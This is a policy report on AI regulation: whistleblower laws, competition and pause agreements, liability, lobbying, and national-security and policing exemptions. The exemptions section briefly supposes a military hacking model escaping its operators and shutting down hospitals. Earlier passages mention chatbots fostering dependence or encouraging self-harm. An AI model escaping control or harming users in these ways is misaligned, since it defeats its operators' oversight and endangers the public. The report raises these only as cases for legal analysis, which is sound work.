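Civil-rights statutes also prohibit retaliation. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, protects workers who oppose discrimination or help investigate it. Congress designed that protection mainly for complaints about how employers treat workers, so it gives less protection to an engineer who reports that a product discriminates against borrowers. But a federal consumer-finance law protects employees who report violations of lending rules, including rules against discrimination.

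These protections leave a gap when harm is lawful or its legality is doubtful. A company might find that its chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, or that an accurate facial-recognition system helps police follow peaceful demonstrators where that is legal. An employee could consider either deeply wrong but have no breach to report. Where the law is unclear, the reasonable-cause standard helps, but the employee takes a considerable risk that a judge will later find their belief in a breach unreasonable.

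Section 1102.5 covers more reports whenever a legislature creates a new duty. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so staff are now protected if they report a company that has none. When a state repeals a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado did in 2026, it removes a violation that staff could have reported under a law like California's. Legislators who want to protect reports of present harms can therefore do a good deal without changing whistleblower law.

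Whistleblower protections also need to cover the people who see the harm. In hiring and welfare, these are often recruiters or caseworkers, and public servants warned about some welfare scandals long before ministers acted. SB 53 protects only the staff of frontier developers. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code also protects employees of deployers, including public agencies, but only in California.

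### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators dropped a provision from earlier drafts. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

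New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of dangers that break no law as well as reports of violations, and it sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. It also protects individual contractors and former employees. Workers usually have to try to notify their employer before they go to a public body. Even so, the law, which never mentions AI, gives someone at a frontier laboratory's New York office broader protection than SB 53 gives a colleague in San Francisco.

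U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount for a report to qualify, and companies couldn't use arbitration agreements to keep disputes out of court.

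The bill's definition of a violation serves both agendas. It includes any breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, so it would cover illegal discrimination by a small hiring model. It also includes failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, which could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as a model that helps to make a pathogen. It would not cover lawful surveillance. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and widen the proposals, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

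The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to breaches of that Act since 2 August 2026. The Directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation at work, which LawAI considers important when both partners in a couple work in the same industry. Whistleblowers may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

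In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches by providers of general-purpose models. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. Article 87 of the AI Act now protects people who report breaches of the Act, but this protection did not apply during the channel's first eight months.

Among laws relevant to present harms, the Directive covers data protection and consumer protection but not equality law, though member states may go further. Someone at a hiring-software company can already report a breach of the AI Act's bans or of data-protection law. They will be able to report breaches of the high-risk rules only when those rules start to apply, so the delay to the rules has also delayed this whistleblower right.

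| Law | Who is protected | Reports it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, special right | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger to health or safety from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | In force |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to health or safety | In force; the RAISE Act adds nothing |
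| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; substantial dangers; security vulnerabilities | Proposed; lapses in January unless passed |
| EU Directive with the AI Act | Almost anyone with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

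### Warnings about bias and social harm

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 Google objected to a paper by Gebru and others on the bias and environmental impact of large language models. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Mitchell protested about Gebru's treatment. Google dismissed her in 2021 and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell later told a Senate hearing that when you blow the whistle, it is "you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers, the San Francisco Public Press reports.

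Building a biased language model isn't in itself illegal, so section 1102.5 would probably not have protected Gebru for writing the paper. SB 53 would not do so today, since bias isn't a catastrophic risk. But she had also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's treatment of women and minority staff, and civil-rights law protects reasonable complaints about discrimination at work. She therefore had a better legal claim for criticising her workplace than for reporting a problem with the product.

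Workers can even make such complaints in public. Ifeoma Ozoma broke a non-disclosure agreement in 2020 to accuse Pinterest of racial and sex discrimination, then campaigned for a Californian law that now stops employers from using settlement and severance agreements to hide unlawful discrimination at work. Staff at frontier AI companies have weaker protection. SB 53 voids contracts that would stop covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients, but a promise never to criticise the company in public, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, could still be enforceable.

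In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal research on, among other things, how Instagram affected teenage girls. Making a teenager feel worse about her body broke no obvious law, but misleading investors would be illegal, so Haugen filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has strong whistleblower rules. She also gave documents to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. Facebook said she had misrepresented the research. The securities rules protected her complaints to the Commission much more clearly than her disclosures to the newspaper, and they did so only because the harm could also be described as a fraud on shareholders.

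OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce more explicit content. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

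Beiermeister's protection in California would depend on what she told her superiors. Section 1102.5 applied if she had reasonable cause to think the product would break a child-protection law, but not if she only thought it harmful. SB 53 would not have helped because the danger was not catastrophic. The federal bill could protect a warning about children's health even if the product broke no law. Under any of these laws, a court would still have to decide why OpenAI dismissed her, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one in her position can prove retaliation.

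### OpenAI's three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on making its models safe. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out their accounts:

- Korbak was told, in a conversation and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
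- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies having shared any.
- Wang says the reason was access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for work and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said that the company strongly agreed with their safety recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement inside the company.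 *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of October that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

All three were probably covered employees, but SB 53 still might not have helped them. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to their contact with outside evaluators, who aren't among the Act's protected recipients. Section 1102.5 and the federal bill don't list them either. The EU Directive would protect a conversation with METR only if it counted as a justified public disclosure, which is unlikely for confidential talks between researchers. Wang's letter with the other two came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them.

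The dismissed employees would have a stronger position if they had warned a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law. The California Attorney General now accuses OpenAI of missing signs of trouble, and an employee who had reported those signs internally could argue that section 1102.5 protected the report. The NPR and ABC News accounts mention no such warning. If an employee did give one and it contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A properly documented breach of policy might provide that evidence. If Korbak is right that he received no written reasons, he has little to check such evidence against before going to court.

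A legislature could fix the largest gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected reports, provided they work for the developer or a regulator and are bound to keep trade secrets. It should also protect the evaluators' own staff, since LawAI notes that SB 53 leaves them out, and require companies to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who has worked with the evaluators. The same clause would suit bias audits. An engineer at a hiring-software vendor would then be protected when telling the auditor, before the audit was published, that the company had supplied test data instead of data on its real applicants.

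## Limiting the power of AI companies

Audits and protected whistleblowers give outsiders information, but a rich company can resist acting on it or persuade legislators to repeal the rules that produced it. Campaigners on both catastrophic risk and present harms therefore want to limit the companies' power, though their reasons are in tension. Those who fear a catastrophe mostly complain that AI companies compete too hard, while those concerned with present harms more often complain that a few firms dominate.

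### Racing and concentration

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats racing as a collective-action problem. Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down for safety work. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Felstead points out that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but no lab paused.

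Company leaders now describe the problem in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" makes AI's risks more acute. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

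The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that new AI companies still depend on a few large technology firms for cloud computing, data and customers. These firms can automatically move business customers onto AI features and raise the price. Employers use AI to monitor work and make it more routine, retailers use it to set prices for individual customers, and governments buy systems that the people affected can't contest. The institute also warns that an outage at one cloud provider could hit banks, hospitals and schools together, which should concern AI safety advocates too.

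Some of its economic claims are now out of date. In 2025 it said that AI had no profit-making uses, but Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026. Others dispute that the industry is concentrated. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market with new entrants, rivalry and experimentation, in which OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic is apparently ahead in business services.

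A handful of AI companies may compete hard on capability while the people their products are used to judge have no say. More competition helps customers who can switch vendors, but job applicants aren't the customers for hiring software. Employers are, so five vendors may compete on price and speed and all ignore bias.

### Merger control and structural separation

Merger control lets an authority stop one company from buying or taking control of another. Structural separation bars a company from operating in two connected markets. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, for example, preventing chip designers from investing in AI developers.

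Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories could reduce catastrophic risk by keeping suppliers independent. A cloud company that owns no AI laboratory has less reason to overlook a dangerous training run, though it would still lose revenue by refusing one. More suppliers would also make it less likely that one compromised model disrupts a whole economy. They could reduce present harms too, because a welfare agency with several vendors to choose from can replace one that won't explain its errors. An agency that likes the savings may not want to, however.

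Authorities have struggled to apply merger rules to AI partnerships, which often involve investment and cloud contracts without a takeover. In May 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it did not believe the companies had ceased to be distinct. The AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* accuses the authority of giving up. A rule could require companies to notify the authority of any large investment or exclusive computing deal with a frontier developer.

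Court remedies in technology markets have been slow and fairly mild. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and initially its AI investments too, but later dropped the second demand, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America’s AI Edge*. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Two months later another judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. The Google case took five years to reach a remedy, and AI laboratories release several generations of models in that time. Neither the Google case nor the Meta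 case was about safety or discrimination.

### Liability for harm

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage by making them pay for what they cause. It doesn't require a compute threshold or a list of covered uses. The human-rights advocates writing in Just Security want liability and remedy rules enforced by oversight bodies and courts.

Liability law already covers some present harms that frontier AI laws leave out. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's recruiting software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action. A vendor sued on this theory can't defend itself by arguing that its model is too small to be covered. In August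 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility. It introduced parental controls the following month, though it may have planned them anyway.

Victims still have to know that software was involved and prove that it caused their loss. A rejected job applicant with a career break probably doesn't know whether software was involved or caused the rejection, so liability depends on notices and record-keeping duties that expose a pattern.

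Liability for catastrophes fails for a different reason: no company can pay for them. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster but could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, while the company's expected bill is only $1 billion. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would be well worth it for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers also cap what they pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become disasters. A court could then make a company pay much more than the cleanup cost of an incident such as the Hugging Face attack.

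California's SB 1047 took a simpler approach. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the 2024 bill would have imposed a duty of reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or over $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages for breaches. SB 53 contains no such duty. General negligence law still applies, but a court would have to work out what reasonable care means for a frontier developer after a disaster.

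### What companies got removed from the state bills

Companies also use their power on the legislature. The three main frontier bills all lost provisions before they reached their final form.

| Bill | Provisions removed or weakened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | A new state agency for frontier models; penalties for negligent safety practices before any harm occurs | Vetoed September 2024 |
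| SB 53, California | Yearly independent audits from 2030; whistleblower protection for contractors, board members and officers | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | A ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; independent audits; fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Final text March 2026, with fines of up to $1 million and $3 million |

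The link to lobbying is clearest for SB 1047. Anthropic asked for several of the changes in a July 2024 letter, and legislators made many of them in August, though OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. For the other two, the deletions match the companies' objections, but legislators may also have found some of those objections reasonable. Governor Newsom complained in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Critics make the same argument about present harms, and the law he signed a year later has the same gap.

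Companies are now spending on elections too. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. People who have been denied benefits by software are not funding either side.

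The US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision prevents legislatures from capping what companies spend independently on elections. Legislatures can still require disclosure, restrict officials from moving straight to the companies they regulated, and publish every amendment a company proposes under the company's name. A company could still ask for weaker audits, but voters and journalists would know who had asked. Publishing amendments would work equally well for bills on pathogens and credit scoring.

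### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier rules should cover developers based on how much they spend rather than which models they train. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think this trigger would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models. It would also end disputes about whether an update counts as a new model. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger, but banking and labour law already have tests for whether businesses are under common control.

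For catastrophic risk, the main gain is that duties could cover everything dangerous the company does, not only the models it builds. For example, an employee might sabotage its security systems, a spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models might work together in ways that no test of a single model would show. A spending trigger also covers a young company with huge investment and no income, which escapes the extra duties in SB 53 because its revenue is below the law's threshold.

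A company-wide law could also reduce some present harms, if the legislature wrote duties for them. If a developer spent $4 billion on research, the law would cover both its chatbot and any small CV-ranking model it sold, so a regulator could require one complaints system for both. The law would not cover the ten-person vendor of the county's fraud-scoring program. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't try to cover it, and they leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, to other law.

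Ball and Ramakrishnan are sceptical of the use-based rules that would cover that vendor. Under a 2025 Texas bill, they argue, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example shows the danger of defining "decision" too loosely, but it is weaker evidence against a law like Colorado's, which covers software that materially influences important decisions. They themselves compare their approach to financial regulation, where consumer-protection law operates alongside rules for large institutions.

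### Licences and barriers to entry

Stronger regulation would require AI companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. A licensing authority could block a dangerous release, and it could require hiring software to be tested for bias before anyone used it.

Critics of licensing argue that it protects firms that already have a licence. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 50% for one earning $10 million. In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for regulation want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, predicted queues of models awaiting approval and called licensing "a DMV for AI", referring to the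 American offices that license drivers (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

Privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can entrench large companies, though it does not always do so. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites after Europe's GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and because they tended to drop smaller ones, concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both effects had faded overall by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

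A high spending threshold avoids most of the burden that rules for frontier developers would place on start-ups, which pay nothing to comply until they are large. Exempting small vendors from a licence for hiring software would defeat its purpose, because they do much of the harm. A legislature could instead fund a public testing service, so that small firms don't have to buy their own audits.

### Slowdowns and competition law

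Competition law makes it hard for AI companies to agree to stop racing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products.

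Felstead compares three designs for pauses by AI laboratories. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor whose tests trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk because the clauses it needs to work, on notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove a conspiracy. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

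On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Altman said that the companies needn't wait for an exemption, while Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

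Critics of the companies disagree more about who should manage the danger than about the danger itself. Karpf agrees that racing is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

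A company can achieve little by acting alone. Felstead quotes Anthropic's admission that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes principles for legislation as well as listing voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model passes a defined danger threshold, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. For both agendas, that seems better than an exemption. Legislators would set the terms in public, and the companies would have no protected forum where they might also discuss prices, wages or which customers to drop. Congress hasn't passed such a statute, so a narrower step would be a safe harbour for sharing test results and warnings. The Justice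 Department and the FTC asked for comments in February 2026 on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. A safe harbour could cover warnings about suicidal users or fake nude images as well as pathogens, provided that its definition of safety wasn't limited to catastrophic risk.

### Break-ups and open weights

Separating a laboratory from the company that funds it might slow the laboratory down, or might leave it so short of revenue that it cuts its safety work. Splitting one laboratory into two would more clearly add a competitor to the AI race. During the Google case, OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, so a remedy against one dominant firm could have given another frontier developer hundreds of millions of users. Authorities that order a sale could at least prevent that by excluding buyers above a size threshold.

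Publishing a model's weights spreads power more directly. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' data to a cloud company, and a university can test it for bias without asking permission. But anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong. This raises the risk of misuse involving pathogens, and also of present harms such as fraud and fake nude images, which small models already make easy. One workable rule would let developers publish weights unless tests showed that the model gave substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. That rule would not address fake images, so a legislature also needs to impose duties on the sites that host and distribute them.

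### The tool that depends least on the harm

Merger control doesn't require anyone to define a harm, but it can reduce one harm while increasing another. Blocking a merger may help customers who need another supplier but intensify a race between AI developers. Liability covers injuries of any kind, but it works best for harms that are large enough to notice and not too large for the company to compensate. Company-level rules apply only to the harms their duties mention.

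Limits on lobbying and on immunity from state law depend least on which harm is at issue, because they protect a legislature's ability to act on any harm it chooses. The best evidence is the 2026 fight over a federal draft that would have overridden state AI laws, in which groups opposed the same clause without having to share priorities. The ACLU warned that the draft could block privacy, anti-discrimination and AI safety laws alike. Civil-rights campaigners objected because it left people exposed to discrimination, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for frontier safeguards, published a letter against pre-emption from more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

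These limits don't fix present harms by themselves. A state that keeps its power to regulate may not use it, or may weaken its own law, as Colorado did in 2026.

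## Deciding on exemptions for national security and policing

Most of the duties described so far fall on companies and some on public agencies, but governments have also written exceptions for themselves into these laws. An exemption for national security or policing can cancel the other choices legislators made in a statute, because an exempt agency does not have to report incidents or order audits, however well they defined these terms.

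Exemptions for national security and policing matter for both present harms and catastrophic risk. State surveillance is one of the main present harms that human-rights campaigners describe. Military and intelligence use is also a plausible route to catastrophe, because armies and spy agencies connect models to weapons and hacking tools on networks that outsiders can't inspect.

### What the laws leave out

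The EU AI Act has the widest exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". None of the Act, including its bans, applies to these systems. An intelligence service could therefore scrape photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition database without breaching the Act, although a police force could not.

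The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor that does the same work. Recital 24, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the Act, deals with systems that have several purposes:

- A vendor that sells one product to both an intelligence service and a police force must make the product comply.
- If an army's system passes to the police, even temporarily, the police must ensure that it complies.
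- If an intelligence service adopts a civilian product, the service's own use is exempt.

The exemption mentions only AI systems, while the nearby exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". A regulator could therefore argue that a general-purpose model sold only to armies is still subject to the rules for models.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar gap. States that ratify it don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) notes that the convention restates states' existing human-rights obligations as a counterweight.

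California's SB 53 exempts no one, but in AGORA's copy of the text, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon must still publish a safety plan, but the plan need not consider the Pentagon's lawful uses of the model. An engineer who feared that a lawful military use would kill hundreds of people probably couldn't rely on the Act's special whistleblower right.

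The exclusion for lawful federal activity is unclear about accidents. If the Pentagon lawfully ran a hacking model that escaped its operators and shut down hospitals, the developer could argue that the risk was excluded because running the model was lawful. The state could argue that it wasn't excluded because the government didn't choose the escape. A drafter could avoid the dispute by excluding only harm that federal officials lawfully intend. Risks from a foreign army's use of the same model do count, because the exclusion covers only the federal government.

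### Police and live facial recognition

The AI Act treats the police differently from intelligence services. Police are covered, with special exceptions, the best known of which concerns real-time remote biometric identification. This means comparing people's faces or other bodily features with a watchlist as they pass a camera. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on it in public places, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts. The final Act bans police use except for three purposes:

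- searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes
- preventing certain threats to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes, which range from rape and armed robbery to environmental crime

Before using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority, according to Mishcon de Reya. In an emergency they can start at once, but they must request permission within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. The European Commission's *Recital 36* adds that two regulators should be told of every use and report to the Commission each year. Police can use the technology only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* notes that member states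 can also set stricter limits or ban the practice.

These conditions cover only live use, though a demonstrator whom police identify from a recording a week later loses as much privacy as one they identify on the spot. If police run the same software on recordings, the Act treats it as a high-risk use, and the duties for those uses don't start until December 2027. Until then, police searches of recordings have to comply only with data-protection law and any national rules.

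The Act also keeps database entries on police systems from the public. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control into a "secure non-public section" of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities, usually data-protection regulators, can read. Unlike the public entries, these leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic, the instructions for use and the summary of the impact assessment.

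The secrecy goes further than police work requires. Publishing the location of a hidden camera could ruin an investigation, but a suspect learns little from a vendor's name or from knowing that a force scores asylum claims with software. Statewatch's *Automating authority* describes the EU as building a wider infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye".

### Reasons for exemptions and replies to them

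The best legal reason for an exemption is that the legislature lacks authority over national security. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and recital 24 of the AI Act adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. California is similarly limited because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations. These are good reasons for the EU and California to grant exemptions, but they don't apply to a national parliament or to Congress, which can regulate their countries' armies and intelligence services.

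The need for secrecy and speed justifies narrower exemptions than governments usually claim. An intelligence service can't publish a list of the tools it is testing, but it can give the list to officials with security clearance. Police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait weeks for an impact assessment, but the EU's 24-hour rule lets them start searching and justify it afterwards.

Governments also argue that courts and parliamentary committees already supervise the agencies, but that supervision developed around warrants, budgets and operations. A committee may know that an intelligence service has a legal basis for using a model but have nobody who can test how often the model picks the wrong person.

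Critics reply that the agencies decide for themselves when they are exempt. That is more accurate for some exemptions than for others.

| Exemption | Who first decides that it applies | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, national security | The agency or its contractor | A national regulator or a court |
| EU AI Act, live facial recognition | A court or independent authority | A higher court |
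| Council of Europe convention | The state that ratified it | For European states, the European Court of Human Rights, under a separate treaty |
| SB 53, lawful federal activity | The developer | The attorney general, by persuading a court |

The European Union's Court of Justice has tried to limit such decisions. In its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, on laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data, it said that a threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general risk of crime. Verfassungsblog's article explains that, under the ruling, EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in the name of national security, and argues that the AI Act's exemption for contractors contradicts this. The argument is stronger for data than for software, because telecoms companies are required to hand over customers' records, while vendors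 choose to sell programs to agencies. No court has yet decided this question.

Personal data that private companies collected remains subject to EU data-protection law, even when a security agency uses it. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security either, and courts have used it against surveillance:

- In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force hadn't properly checked the software for bias.
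- In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had breached the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants.

The first application in the interception case dated from 2013, and by the time of the final judgment Britain had replaced the law it challenged. Edward Snowden's leaks prompted the case, and without them the applicants would have had little evidence. Human-rights law can therefore correct an exempt system, but usually only after someone finds out about the system. Human-rights law also doesn't require the agency to test a model or report its failures.

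### Facial recognition in London and American immigration enforcement

London's Metropolitan Police regularly uses live facial recognition. It reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts. It counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people.

Ten false alerts is a small sample, and the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was depends on the racial make-up of the crowds that passed the cameras. If 40% of the people were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about once in 80 times. If the share was higher, the result would be less surprising. To check, the force would need to estimate the make-up of the crowds, which it could do from a sample of its footage. Even so, the report gives critics figures to argue about, and publishing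 them a few weeks after the period ended doesn't seem to have stopped the force from making arrests.

American immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search government databases for a match. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked emails. According to an internal document it later published, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed the app in its public inventory of AI systems, giving May 2025 as the start of its use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not yet finished the impact assessment that federal guidance called for before deployment.

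SB 53 would do nothing about either system. If a European border force used a similar app, it would count as a high-risk use from December 2027, so it would need an impact assessment and a regulator could examine it. But its entry would go into the closed register, so the European public could learn less about the app from official records than Americans learned from the inventory. A drafter could combine Europe's duties with America's public list.

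### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Where statutes don't limit how a model is used, the company that supplies it may set its own limits. The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

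American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

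The two sides disagreed about whether the law was a sufficient limit. Two days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it wasn't. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He also said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

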